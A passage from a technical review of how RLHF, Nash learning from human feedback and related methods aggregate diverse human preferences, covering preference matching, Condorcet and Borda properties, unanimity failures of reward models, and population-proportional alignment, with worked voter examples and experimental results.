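They suspect that differences in length are part of the cause, because every extra token makes a text less probable. If each token has a probability of about 0.8, ten extra tokens make a response about nine times less probable, however good it is.

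Replacing the KL divergence with another f-divergence does not remove the bias, because the result still depends on the reference policy. Stopping the training early reduces the bias but, according to Xiao and colleagues, can't remove it, because the training still optimises towards a biased target.

### A penalty that preserves the proportions

The remedy of Xiao and colleagues is to choose the regulariser, the term added to the reward, so that the best policy is exactly the softmax of the rewards. Let π_i be the probability of response i and r_i its reward, and let R be the unknown regulariser. The objective is then

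maximise the sum of π_i × (r_i + R(π_i)) over all responses, with the π_i adding up to one.

At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one response to another must not change the objective. The derivative with respect to π_i must therefore be the same number, −λ, for every response:

r_i + R(π_i) + π_i × R'(π_i) = −λ.

If the optimum is to be the softmax, then r_i = log π_i + c, where c is the same for every response. Substituting this and dropping the index gives

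R(π) + π × R'(π) = −log π + c', where c' = −λ − c.

The left side is the derivative of π × R(π). Integrating both sides and dividing by π therefore gives

R(π) = −log π + C1 + C2/π,

with two arbitrary constants. Neither of them affects the best policy: C1 adds the same amount to the objective under any policy, and C2/π contributes π × C2/π = C2 for each response. The essential part is −log π. Its average under the policy is the policy's entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are.

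The calculation so far only rules out every other form. Rewriting the objective shows that this one works. Leaving out the two constants, the average reward plus the entropy equals log(sum of exp(r_i)) − KL(π ‖ softmax of r), which is largest when the policy π is the softmax of r. For a reward difference of 0.405, the method gives a 60/40 split whatever the reference policy was.

Researchers in reinforcement learning had long added entropy to encourage varied behaviour and tuned its weight by experiment. Preference matching fixes the weight at 1. The scale of the rewards then matters, because doubling all of them would turn a 60/40 split into 69/31. The result also assumes that the language model can represent every possible distribution and that training finds the global optimum. Xiao and colleagues want this proportionality only where there is no single correct answer and the response depends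 on opinions or preferences.

### The variant for natural text

The method broke down when applied directly to language models. With OPT-1.3B, it produced unnatural text, with a perplexity of 2,344, compared with about 7 for standard RLHF. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a model's text is, token by token, and low values generally indicate fluent text. The difference was smaller with Llama-2-7B, where perplexity was 7.15, compared with 5.48 for standard RLHF.

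Xiao and colleagues suggest that this happens because there are so many possible texts. OPT-1.3B has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, which allows about 10^47 texts of just ten tokens, nearly all of them meaningless. If a fluent text scores 20 points higher than a meaningless one, the softmax makes it about 500 million times more probable, but meaningless texts outnumber fluent ones by far more than that. This is the same problem as with duplicated responses, but on a much larger scale.

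The conditional variant counts a response as natural if its probability under the reference policy is at least a threshold α. For natural responses, the regulariser is −log π, as before. For the rest, it is −log(π / π_ref), the ordinary KL penalty with β = 1. The best policy is then proportional to exp(r(y)) for natural responses and to π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)) for the rest. Any two natural responses therefore have the odds that the reward model implies, while responses that are improbable under the reference policy stay improbable.

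The experiments use thresholds of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. At most three whole responses could each have a probability of at least 0.3, and a hundred-token response would hardly ever reach it, so the threshold presumably applies to each token. Exact matching would then hold only between responses in which every token reaches the threshold. At 0.5, usually at most one token qualifies at each step, so the theorem guarantees little about whole responses.

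### What the experiments found

Xiao and colleagues trained versions of OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B on a public preference dataset with 112,000 training examples and 12,500 test examples. They used 20 percent of the data for supervised fine-tuning, 40 percent for the reward model and 40 percent for policy optimisation.

Their main measure is the preference matching divergence. For each test prompt, they generate two responses and calculate the probability of each relative to the other, once from the language model and once from the reward model. The measure is the KL divergence between these two distributions, averaged over the prompts. A value of zero would mean perfect matching.

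For Llama-2-7B, the divergence fell about 29 percent, from 2.23 with standard RLHF to 1.57 with the conditional variant. For OPT-1.3B, it fell 41 percent, from 1.16 to 0.68. The OPT figure is the best of three settings and comes from β = 0.1, where Xiao and colleagues divide the rewards by 0.1 before matching them. This would turn a split of 60 to 40 into 98 to 2. With the original rewards (β = 1), the best improvement for OPT is 24 percent.

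The remaining divergence is large. If the reward model splits a pair 60 to 40, a language model that always produced the more popular response would have a divergence of only 0.51. The language models are therefore a long way from matching the reward model, though the averages do not prove that they collapsed, because many pairs are less evenly split and can produce higher values.

The next table gives the other measures for OPT-1.3B at β = 1.

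| Method | Divergence | Perplexity | Average length | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | 1.17 | 6.64 | 89 | 1.84 |
| Conditional, α = 0.5 | 0.89 | 6.78 | 241 | 1.57 |
| Conditional, α = 0.3 | 0.97 | 7.94 | 257 | 1.20 |
| Conditional, α = 0.1 | 1.10 | 20.82 | 256 | 0.60 |

With α = 0.5, perplexity rises only slightly, but the responses are nearly three times as long. Lengths of 256 and 257 also recur at other values of β, which suggests that many responses hit a length limit.

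The entropy also fell, although the method is supposed to increase it. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the threshold concentrates the model on likely responses. Longer responses could also explain the fall. The reported values are so small that they must be averages per token, and a longer response can have more total entropy even if each token has less. Training may therefore have increased total entropy by making the responses longer rather than more varied.

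Both models are small and old by current standards. The divergence also compares the language model only with the reward model, so a low value would not show that the language model matches people's preferences.

The regulariser is also limited in theory, because it reproduces whatever the reward model contains. For the five voters, perfect policy optimisation would return (0.33, 0.43, 0.25), the lottery that doesn't match their first-choice shares. If the reward model were trained on majority labels, it would return something close to (0, 1, 0). Xiao and colleagues propose changing the reward model too, by weighting its loss with first-choice shares. Developers would have to estimate those shares before training it.

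### When reward models break unanimity

The Borda result assumed that each response can have any score, independently of the others. Real reward models calculate scores from features of the text, so changing the score of one response changes the scores of others. A reward model can therefore violate even unanimity, which only requires y to have a higher reward than y' if all voters prefer y to y'. Preference matching is a much stronger condition because, whenever it applies, it requires y' to have probability 0 in that case.

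Ge and colleagues study linear reward models, which describe each response by a list of numerical features and calculate the reward as a weighted sum of them. The last step of a neural reward model has this form if the rest of the network stays fixed. They prove that a model fitted with the logistic loss, or any of a broad class of similar losses, can contradict a preference that all voters share. It can also depart from the majority's ranking when the majority preferences form a consistent order. Both failures can occur even when each voter's own ranking comes from a weighted sum of the same features.

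In a simplified version of their construction, three voters rank responses by feature 1 plus three times feature 2, and two rank them by the negative of feature 1.

| Response | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Value to the three voters | Value to the two voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 5 | −2 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 4 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −0.01 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.01 |

All five voters prefer response D to response C, but they disagree about every other pair. The best-fitting weights are about 0.19 for feature 1 and 0.13 for feature 2. With these weights, C gets a reward of 0 and D gets about −0.001, so C has the higher reward even though every voter considers it worse.

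This happens because a comparison influences the weights in proportion to the difference between the two responses' features. C and D are nearly identical, so their comparison has hardly any influence, while A and B differ from both of them by at least a hundred times as much. The disputed comparisons therefore determine the weights. The resulting error is tiny in this example, since a softmax would produce C 50.03 percent of the time when choosing between C and D. But nobody prefers C to D, and the theorem does not limit how often such errors occur.

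Training on majority labels does not solve the problem, because Ge and colleagues prove that any rule that produces a linear reward from only the majority's choice on each pair must sometimes violate unanimity. Their alternative fills the ranking from the top, roughly in order of Copeland score, and skips any response that a linear reward can't place next without violating unanimity. This rule satisfies unanimity, and if the majority's choices form a consistent ranking that a linear reward can represent, it returns that ranking.

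A more flexible reward model does not guarantee unanimity either. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) prove in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that violations remain possible when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a small neural network with one hidden layer and suitable limits on its parameters. For polynomials, their proof uses more responses as the degree rises, for example eight for degree 2. Each counterexample is therefore built for a model that has already been chosen, and a model flexible enough to give every compared response any score would avoid violations on those responses.

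Hollender and Kraiczy also show that the choice of comparisons can restore unanimity for linear rewards, although majority order can still fail. In their idealised setting, the differences between the compared responses all have the same length and point equally often in every direction, so no unanimous comparison loses influence because its two responses are closer together than those in other comparisons.

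The unanimity requirement is less interesting for large groups of people, who rarely all agree, than for a handful of written principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness. If each principle acts as a voter, a violation of unanimity means that a response can be less helpful and more harmful than another and still get a higher reward.

Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, ask how far a linear model has to bend to satisfy the axioms. They let each response add a correction, called slack, to its linear reward:

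r(y) = (weighted sum of the features of y) + slack(y).

Suppose that responses a, b and c have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2. A linear reward can only rank them c, b, a or a, b, c. With a weight of 1, adding a slack of 1.001 to b's reward makes the rewards 0, 2.001 and 2, so the ranking is b, c, a.

Nasipuri and colleagues minimise the total slack while requiring every unanimous preference, and every majority preference as far as cycles allow, to hold by a chosen margin. This is a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve efficiently. If the required margin shrinks at least as fast as 1/m², where m is the number of responses, the total slack stays below a constant however many responses there are.

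A developer can calculate slack only for responses that people have compared. A new response gets only a linear reward, which may still violate the axioms. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore also describe a version that penalises the linear part's errors but allows more slack. On a dataset of human deliberation, the linear part of this version violated 16 percent fewer unanimous and majority preferences than an ordinary linear Bradley–Terry model.

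## Does training directly on pairwise preferences meet the requirement?

A reward model gives each response a single score, so it can't represent a Condorcet cycle. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, replaces the reward model with a preference model, a network that takes a prompt and two responses and estimates the pairwise share P(y ≻ y'). Liu and colleagues note that such a model can in principle represent any pairwise shares, including cyclic ones.

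Training is then a game between two policies, π and π'. Each draws a response, and the payoff to π is the probability that a randomly chosen voter prefers its response to the other one:

P(π ≻ π') = sum of π(y) × π'(y') × P(y ≻ y') over all y and y', with P(y ≻ y) = 1/2.

The goal of NLHF is to find the policy whose lowest payoff against any opponent is as high as possible. This policy is part of a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own. Both sides choose from the same set of policies, so an equilibrium policy gets a payoff of at least 1/2 against every opponent.

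For the five voters with views on cars in the city centre, the equilibrium policy always produces the balanced answer y2. Any other policy would score less than 1/2 against an opponent that always produces y2.

### One round of self-play

A developer can't list every possible response and solve the game directly, so the policy plays against itself. Maura-Rivero and colleagues use Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), an algorithm with three steps per round.

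1. The current policy writes several responses to the prompt.
2. Each response gets a reward, which is the average probability that a voter prefers it to one of the other responses.
3. A reinforcement-learning algorithm makes the responses with high rewards more probable.

The next round starts from the new policy. After the last round, the algorithm returns the average of the policies from all rounds.

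If the policy writes y1, y2 and y3 once each for the five voters, the rewards are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4, so y2 becomes more probable. These rewards are half the Borda scores, and so far the method agrees with RLHF. It differs in later rounds, because the opponents change along with the policy.

In the earlier group, three voters have the ranking y1 ≻ y2 ≻ y3 and two have y2 ≻ y3 ≻ y1. Like a reward model, self-play at first favours y2, with rewards of 0.6 for y1, 0.7 for y2 and 0.2 for y3. But y3 soon becomes rare because of its low reward. Once y3 makes up less than a fifth of the opponents, y1 gets the highest reward, and it eventually replaces the other responses.

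The averaging at the end matters when preferences form a cycle. In the three-voter Condorcet cycle, suppose the policy produces y1 half of the time and y2 and y3 a quarter of the time each. Then y3 has the highest expected reward (0.54) because it beats y1. As y3 becomes more common, y2 gains because it beats y3, and then y1 gains because it beats y2. The policy can keep cycling from round to round while the average over rounds approaches equal probabilities.

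### What happens to minorities

Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that, at a fixed prompt and without regularisation, the equilibrium policy is a maximal lottery. If nobody is indifferent, the majority margin between two responses is 2 × P(y ≻ y') − 1. Doubling every payoff and subtracting 1 doesn't change which policy is best, so the game with preference probabilities as payoffs has the same solutions as the game with majority margins. If some voters are indifferent, half of them have to count for each side, as happens in ordinary comparison data provided that indifferent labellers choose at random.

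A 60/40 split between two responses therefore becomes 100/0. Preference matching fails even for groups that have a matching lottery. For the 280 voters above, that lottery is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), but the equilibrium is (1, 0, 0). Liu and colleagues prove that the equilibrium always puts all its probability on one response when the pairwise shares fit a Bradley–Terry model and there are no ties. The response with the highest score is then the Condorcet winner, and both NLHF and fully optimised RLHF without a penalty always produce it.

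### When the equilibrium mixes responses

Liu and colleagues prove that, if no two responses split the voters exactly evenly, an equilibrium policy can consist of a single response only if that response is a Condorcet winner. If it is not, some other response beats it, and an opponent that always produces that other response would hold the policy's win rate below 1/2. When there is a Condorcet winner, the equilibrium is unique.

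A mixed equilibrium contains at least three responses. If it contained only two, one would beat the other, and an opponent could again hold the policy below 1/2 by always producing the stronger one.

A cycle in preferences doesn't guarantee a mixture of responses. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, y1, y2 and y3 form a cycle, but a fourth response is preferred to them 53, 52 and 51 percent of the time, so it gets all the probability.

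How often is there no Condorcet winner? Liu and colleagues answer this for the Luce model described above, with weights between two fixed positive limits. For m labellers (at least three) and n responses, the probability of a Condorcet winner shrinks roughly in proportion to

n^(1 − m/l), where l is half of m, rounded up.

With three labellers this is 1/√n, so a hundred times as many responses make a winner about ten times less likely, ignoring logarithmic factors. The probability still approaches zero if some labellers, such as 49 out of 101, have arbitrary rankings, as long as those rankings are independent of the other labellers' rankings.

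Liu and colleagues present this as evidence that NLHF can preserve minority preferences. However, the variety, like the cycles in the same model, comes from having few labellers. Collecting more judgments about a fixed list of responses with different weights would reveal a Condorcet winner, and the equilibrium would then be to always give that response.

A mixed equilibrium isn't necessarily proportional, either. When three responses form a majority cycle, each gets a probability proportional to the majority margin between the other two. Suppose two voters have the ranking y1 ≻ y2 ≻ y3, two have y3 ≻ y1 ≻ y2, and one has y2 ≻ y3 ≻ y1. The first-choice shares are (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), but the equilibrium is (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). Although y1 and y3 have equal first-choice shares, y3 gets three times the probability of y1 because y1 beats y2 by three votes, while the other two margins are one vote each.

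### Other payoffs and the Smith set

The payoff can also be a function of the pairwise share. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, study every game whose payoff is Ψ(P(y ≻ y')), where Ψ maps shares to real numbers. When Ψ(t) = t, the game is NLHF. When Ψ(t) = log(t / (1 − t)), the payoff is the log-odds, which equals r(y) − r(y') in a Bradley–Terry model, so each side maximises its own average reward, as in RLHF.

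One property they examine involves the Smith set, the smallest non-empty set of responses that each beat every response outside it. A Smith set always exists, even when there is no Condorcet winner. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only member of the set, while in the three-voter cycle the set contains all three responses. Maura-Rivero and colleagues give the example of a request to summarise the French Revolution, where no single summary is likely to beat all others but a majority might prefer any of several good ones to the rest.

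A method is Smith consistent if it gives positive probability only to responses in this set. The next table gives the conditions that Shi and colleagues prove necessary and sufficient when there are no ties. For the last two rows, they also assume that Ψ is continuous at 1/2.

| Property | Condition on Ψ |
|---|---|
| A Condorcet winner gets all the probability | Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t below 1/2, and Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(1/2) for t above 1/2 |
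| Also, the policy is mixed if there is no Condorcet winner | Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t below 1/2, and Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) ≥ 2Ψ(1/2) for every t |
| Smith consistency | Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t below 1/2, and Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2) for every t |

NLHF and the log-odds game meet all three conditions. But Smith consistency doesn't guarantee that every response in the Smith set gets a positive probability. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses in a cycle where the only equilibrium is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0).

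Shi and colleagues see the conditions as a sign of robustness, because a learned preference model can be wrong about the size of a majority and still lead to the Condorcet winner, as long as it correctly predicts which response the majority prefers. Smith consistency also needs the estimates of P(y ≻ y') and P(y' ≻ y) to add up to one, which several preference models in use don't guarantee. But this robustness is also why the minority's preferences disappear, since training that gives the same result for majorities of 51 and 99 percent can't reproduce either split.

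### Why no smooth payoff gives the matching lottery

A payoff that violates the conditions in the table might still produce the matching lottery. Shi and colleagues rule this out for smooth payoffs. They start from a target lottery p in which every probability is positive and set two requirements for the payoff when π produces response i and π' produces response j:

- if i = j, the payoff is a constant C;
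- otherwise, the payoff is f(p_i / p_j) for some smooth function f.

Neither C nor f may depend on the target or on n, the number of possible responses. These requirements reflect what developers can learn from comparisons. In a group with the matching lottery p, the pairwise share depends only on the ratio p_i / p_j, so every smooth Ψ meets these requirements. By the theorem, no such payoff makes p the unique equilibrium policy for every target p.

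For the proof, suppose there were one. If p is the only optimal policy, it must do equally well against every response of the opponent. Otherwise the opponent would avoid some response, and π could change slightly without doing worse. Therefore

C × p_j + (sum of p_i × f(p_i / p_j) over i ≠ j) = the same number for every j.

Now take at least five responses and move a little probability from one to another. The equation must hold for the new target too, and comparing the changes for different j leaves only functions of the form

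f(x) = A × log x + B + D/x.

With this f, the left side of the equation becomes

(a number that is the same for every j) − A × log p_j + (C + (n − 1) × D − B) × p_j.

It can be equal for every j and every target only if A = 0 and B = C + (n − 1) × D. Since f must not change with n, D must also be 0. Then f equals C everywhere, so all outcomes have the same payoff and every policy is an equilibrium policy. The target is therefore not the only one, which completes the proof.

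(The published proof leaves out the logarithmic term. It takes a limit that exists only if the slope of x × f(x) stays finite near zero, which isn't true of the log-odds payoff. The calculation above excludes that payoff too, so the theorem stands.)

Matching would require dropping the assumption that the payoff is independent of n, the number of possible responses. Shi and colleagues point out that matching becomes possible if the payoff is n − 1 when both policies produce the same response and −p_j / p_i otherwise. For a 60/40 split, the payoff is 1 for two identical responses, −0.67 if π produces y1 and π' produces y2, and −1.5 in the reverse case. A policy with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 then gets an average payoff of 0 against either response, and any other policy averages less than 0 against one of them.

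This would be hard to use with a language model. The number of possible texts is enormous and unknown, and two long texts are almost never the same, so the large payoff for identical responses would hardly ever occur in training. Shi and colleagues leave open whether a payoff that is continuous but not smooth could work.

### Experiments with three colours

Maura-Rivero and colleagues compared self-play with RLHF on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. The prompt asked for a favourite colour out of red, blue and green or, in one experiment, only red and blue. For each of the 2,048 comparisons in an experiment, they drew two colours and a member of an artificial population, and recorded which colour that member preferred. They trained one copy of the model with RLHF and another with SPO, the self-play method, both without a KL penalty.

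| Population | First-choice shares | RLHF | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × red ≻ green ≻ blue, 3 × blue ≻ red ≻ green | red 0.4, blue 0.6 | red, almost always | blue, almost always |
| 2 × red ≻ blue, 3 × blue ≻ red | red 0.4, blue 0.6 | blue, almost always | blue, almost always |
| Condorcet cycle | 1/3 each | one arbitrary colour (green) | about 1/3 each |

The first population has the same structure as the group in the self-play example above, with blue as y1, red as y2 and green as y3. Adding green, which nobody ranks first, changes the RLHF model's answer from blue to red, while the self-play model still answers blue.

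Maura-Rivero and colleagues conclude that self-play better reflects the population's preferences, meaning that the model returns the majority's favourite, is unaffected by irrelevant options and varies its answer when preferences form a cycle. But in the second experiment both methods almost eliminate red, which two people in five prefer, so they fail equally at preference matching.

The experiments test little beyond the theory. The self-play model got its rewards from a table of vote shares in the data, so the experiments don't show how well a preference model generalises to new texts. The training also forced a tenth of each batch to be an even sample of the colours, which helps exploration when there are three possible answers but has no obvious equivalent for open-ended text. Finally, the RLHF model had no KL penalty, so theory predicts that it will collapse to one colour.

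### What the KL penalty changes

In practice, NLHF also penalises both policies for moving away from the reference policy π_ref. Liu and colleagues analyse only the limit in which these penalties vanish. If both have the same strength τ, the payoff to π becomes

P(π ≻ π') − τ × KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ × KL(π' ‖ π_ref).

Let w(y) be the probability that a voter prefers y to a response drawn from the equilibrium policy. Against that policy, π faces the same problem as in RLHF, with w(y) as the reward. The equilibrium therefore satisfies

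π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(w(y)/τ) / Z,

where w itself depends on π. With two responses, w(y1) − w(y2) is always P(y1 ≻ y2) − 1/2, which makes the solution easy to calculate. The next table gives the probability of the more popular response when the reference policy produces both equally often.

| Voters | τ = 1 | τ = 0.25 | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.73 | > 0.99 |
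| 90/10 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.98 | > 0.99 |

The penalty restores some probability to the minority's preference, and τ = 0.25 reproduces a close split almost exactly. But no single τ works for every split, because the payoff rises linearly with the pairwise share, while the log-odds rise increasingly fast as the share approaches 1. Matching a 60/40 split requires a τ of 0.247, and matching a 90/10 split requires 0.182. For the five voters, τ = 0.25 with a uniform reference policy gives (0.32, 0.43, 0.25), nearly the same lottery as the softmax of the fitted reward model.

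The reference policy also distorts the proportions, as in RLHF, because its odds multiply the result. Maura-Rivero and colleagues object that a KL penalty in RLHF leaves the model somewhere between the preferences in the data and an unaligned pretrained model, and the same objection applies here.

A different regulariser can achieve preference matching. Shi and colleagues leave regularised games to future work, but one case is simple. Each policy's payoff is the log-odds plus its own entropy, with a weight of 1 on the entropy. In a Bradley–Terry group, each side then maximises its average reward plus its entropy, whatever the other side does. The unique solution is the softmax of the rewards, which is the matching lottery. The entropy term produces these proportions, so this is the entropy method of Xiao and colleagues in the form of a game.

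### Unbeaten or proportional

Without regularisation, NLHF is faithful to the group in the sense that a randomly drawn voter would choose a response sampled from its equilibrium policy over one sampled from any other policy at least half the time.

The matching lottery fails this test whenever one response is a Condorcet winner. For the 280 voters, a policy that always produces y1 beats the matching lottery (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) in 58 percent of comparisons. The lottery loses because it sometimes produces y2 or y3, as it must to represent the voters who prefer them. A better preference model or more training can't resolve this conflict between the two standards. NLHF suits a developer who wants a policy that no majority would vote to replace, but not a developer who wants 40 percent of the voters to account for 40 percent of the answers.

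## Can the distribution be recovered from the data that developers collect?

RLHF and NLHF both learn from pairwise comparisons, and the example of 280 voters above shows that pairwise shares alone do not determine first-choice shares. A developer who wants to reproduce first-choice shares therefore needs to know how much those shares can vary given the same comparisons, and which other data would determine them.

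### Two groups with the same pairwise shares

Suppose a second group of five people ranks the responses about cars in the city centre.

| Number of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | y2 (both sides) | y1 (for the ban) | y3 (against) |
| 2 | y3 (against) | y1 (for the ban) | y2 (both sides) |

As in the original group, 40 percent prefer y1 to y2, 60 percent prefer y1 to y3 and 60 percent prefer y2 to y3. But the first-choice shares are (0, 0.6, 0.4) instead of (0.4, 0.2, 0.4). A rule that uses only pairwise shares must return the same lottery for both groups, so it can't match both sets of first-choice shares. The best compromise is their average, (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), which puts a fifth of the probability on the wrong response in either case.

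The ambiguity arises because two voters with opposite rankings cancel out in every comparison. The original group consists of two such pairs and one voter with the ranking y2 ≻ y1 ≻ y3. Replacing each pair with one voter who ranks y2 ≻ y1 ≻ y3 and one who ranks y3 ≻ y1 ≻ y2 produces the second group without changing any pairwise share.

In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use a similar pair of groups to prove that no method based on pairwise shares can implement random dictatorship. More comparisons or a larger reward model would not help, because the proof assumes the developer already knows every pairwise share exactly.

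### What pairwise shares do reveal

Everyone who ranks a response first prefers it to each of the others. Its first-choice share w(y) therefore can't be larger than its smallest pairwise share, which we can call u(y):

w(y) ≤ u(y) = the smallest P(y ≻ z) over all other responses z.

For the five voters, the upper bounds on first-choice shares are 0.4 for y1, 0.6 for y2 and 0.4 for y3. These also imply lower bounds, because the shares add up to one. If y1 and y3 have at most 0.4 each, y2 has at least 0.2.

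| | Smallest pairwise share | Possible first-choice shares | Original group | Second group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 0.4 | 0 to 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| y2 | 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| y3 | 0.4 | 0 to 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Kim and colleagues call a list of first-choice shares feasible if some complete profile has both these first-choice shares and the observed pairwise shares. This is the case when people could be grouped by the response they rank first, with each group's share of the population matching the list, so that the groups' pairwise shares, weighted by group size, average to the observed ones. The set of feasible lists is hard to compute when there are many responses, so Kim and colleagues work with the upper bounds, which every feasible list satisfies.

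With three responses, the gap between u(y) and w(y) is the largest number of opposite pairs that we can form with y in the middle, divided by the number of voters. In the original group, y2 is in the middle of both pairs, so its gap is 2/5, or 0.4. In a large population, every list within the bounds is possible, because any mixture of the three kinds of pair would produce the same comparisons. With more than three responses, the bounds may also include lists that no group of voters with consistent rankings could have.

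### Population-proportional alignment

Since exact matching is impossible, Kim and colleagues ask only that no response fall too far below its first-choice share. A rule satisfies α-population-proportional alignment if

p(y) / w(y) ≥ α for every response y that somebody ranks first.

The number α lies between 0 and 1 and may depend on the profile. If α = 1, each response's probability is at least its first-choice share. The probabilities and the shares both sum to 1, so the lottery must equal the first-choice shares.

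Their algorithm makes each probability proportional to the upper bound:

p(y) = u(y) / (sum of u(z) over all responses z).

Because w(y) is at most u(y), the ratio p(y) / w(y) is at least 1 divided by the sum of the bounds. For the five voters, the bounds sum to 1.4 and the lottery is (0.29, 0.43, 0.29), so every response gets at least 1/1.4, or 71 percent, of its first-choice share, whichever group produced the comparisons. No other rule could guarantee more from the same data. Any one response might have a first-choice share as high as its bound, so a rule that guarantees a fraction α must give every response at least α times its bound. That requires a total probability of at least 1.4α, which cannot exceed 1, so α is at most 1/1.4.

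Developers can compute the sum of the bounds from the comparisons, so they know how good the guarantee is in a particular case. With two responses, the sum is 1 and the lottery equals the pairwise shares. The sum is also 1 for the three-voter Condorcet cycle, where each response's smallest pairwise share is 1/3, so the comparisons establish that each response is the favourite of a third of the voters.

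Kim and colleagues also bound the sum in terms of the profile. Let a and b be the two largest first-choice shares among n responses, and let N be the number of responses to which no alternative is preferred by a share of δ or more. Then

sum of the bounds ≤ (N − 1)(1 − a) + (1 − b) + (n − N)(1 − δ).

For the five voters and δ = 0.6, only y2 counts towards N, and the right side is 0 + 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4, which is the exact value. The guarantee is strong when there are few serious contenders or when one favourite dominates.

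The guarantee can also be very weak. Suppose voters split evenly on every pair of responses. Any lottery over n responses gives at least one of them a probability of at most 1/n. Half of the voters might rank that response first and the other half rank it last, with all other comparisons balanced. It would then get at most 2/n of its first-choice share, so no rule based on pairwise shares can guarantee every group more than that. With 100 responses, the favourite of half of the voters could get a probability of only 1 percent. The algorithm reaches the 2/n limit because u(y) + u(z) ≤ P(y ≻ z) + P(z ≻ y) = 1 for any two responses, so the bounds average at most 1/2 and sum to at most n/2.

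The guarantee also sets only a lower bound, so a response can still get too much probability. For the original five voters, y2 gets more than twice its first-choice share. The algorithm doesn't satisfy preference matching either. For the 280 voters, the first-choice shares and the matching lottery are both (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), but the algorithm returns (0.49, 0.29, 0.22).

### Limits on manipulation

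The algorithm satisfies two standard axioms. Moving a response up on a ballot never lowers its probability (monotonicity), and a response that everyone ranks below some other response gets probability 0. Kim and colleagues add a new axiom about groups of voters who share a favourite and change their ballots together. Under population-bounded manipulability, their favourite y can reach a probability of at most

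γ1 × w(y) + γ2, where γ1 > 0 and γ1 + γ2 = 1.

Therefore, only a group that includes everyone could make its favourite certain. Random dictatorship satisfies the axiom with γ1 = 1 and γ2 = 0, so no group's influence can exceed its share of the voters. RLHF without a penalty violates the axiom whatever the constants. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, 30 percent of voters have the ranking y1 ≻ y2 ≻ y3, 45 percent have y2 ≻ y1 ≻ y3 and 25 percent have y3 ≻ y1 ≻ y2. y1 has the highest Borda score, but if the 45 percent falsely rank it last, y2 overtakes it and gets all the probability.

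The new algorithm's constants, 1/2 and 1/2, give a loose limit that would allow a group of 10 percent to reach 55 percent. A tighter limit is u(y) / (u(y) + 1 − w(y)), which is 0.4 for the two supporters of the ban. They can reach it by reporting y1 ≻ y3 ≻ y2. The smallest pairwise share of y2 then falls from 0.6 to 0.2, and the lottery changes from (0.29, 0.43, 0.29) to (0.4, 0.2, 0.4). The supporters gain if they value the compromise, y2, at less than the average of their values for y1 and y3, so the algorithm isn't strategyproof. But in this case the false ballots only move the lottery to the true first-choice shares.

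### Moving towards the Condorcet winner

Proportional alignment conflicts with Condorcet consistency even when there are only two responses, because giving the majority's choice all the probability leaves the minority's with none. Kim and colleagues let developers choose a point in between with a parameter β:

p(y) is proportional to u(y) × exp(β × u(y)).

A Condorcet winner's smallest pairwise share is above 0.5 and every other response's is below 0.5, so a large β concentrates the probability on the Condorcet winner. The result for the five voters is as follows.

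| β | y1 | y2 | y3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.67 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

### Experiments with films and language models

Kim and colleagues first tested the algorithm on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. They drew 100,000 pairwise comparisons in each of 50 runs and measured α as the lowest ratio of a film's probability in the lottery to its first-choice share. They also measured the win rate, the probability that a randomly chosen voter prefers a film drawn from the lottery to one drawn uniformly at random.

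RLHF and NLHF had win rates of 0.78 and 0.77, but both had an α of 0. With β = 0, the new algorithm had a win rate of 0.60 and an α of 0.49, so every film got at least about half of its first-choice share. The average upper bound was 0.19, so the 20 bounds summed to about 3.8 and guaranteed an α of only 0.26. Manipulation by one group raised its favourite's probability by 6.1 percentage points on average under RLHF, 1.2 under NLHF and 0.09 under the new algorithm with β = 1.

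A language model can't compare a response with every alternative to find the response's smallest pairwise share. Kim and colleagues therefore trained a selector, a model that learns which alternatives a response does worst against. They then trained the language model towards the lottery that follows from the selector's output, and compared this method with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

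The language model was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. One task was to name a favourite colour out of ten, and it used 10,000 comparisons from 1,000 simulated voters. The other two tasks used 52,000 prompts and two simulated groups, making up 80 and 20 percent of the population. In one of these tasks, the groups disagreed on whether answers should be written for primary-school pupils or PhD students, and in the other, they disagreed on whether answers should be friendly or unfriendly.

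| Task | Measure | β = 0 | β = 1 | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | Win rate | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Colours | α | 0.088 | 0.0003 | 0.0000 |
| Expertise | Win rate | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Expertise | α | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Style | Win rate | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Style | α | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.38 |

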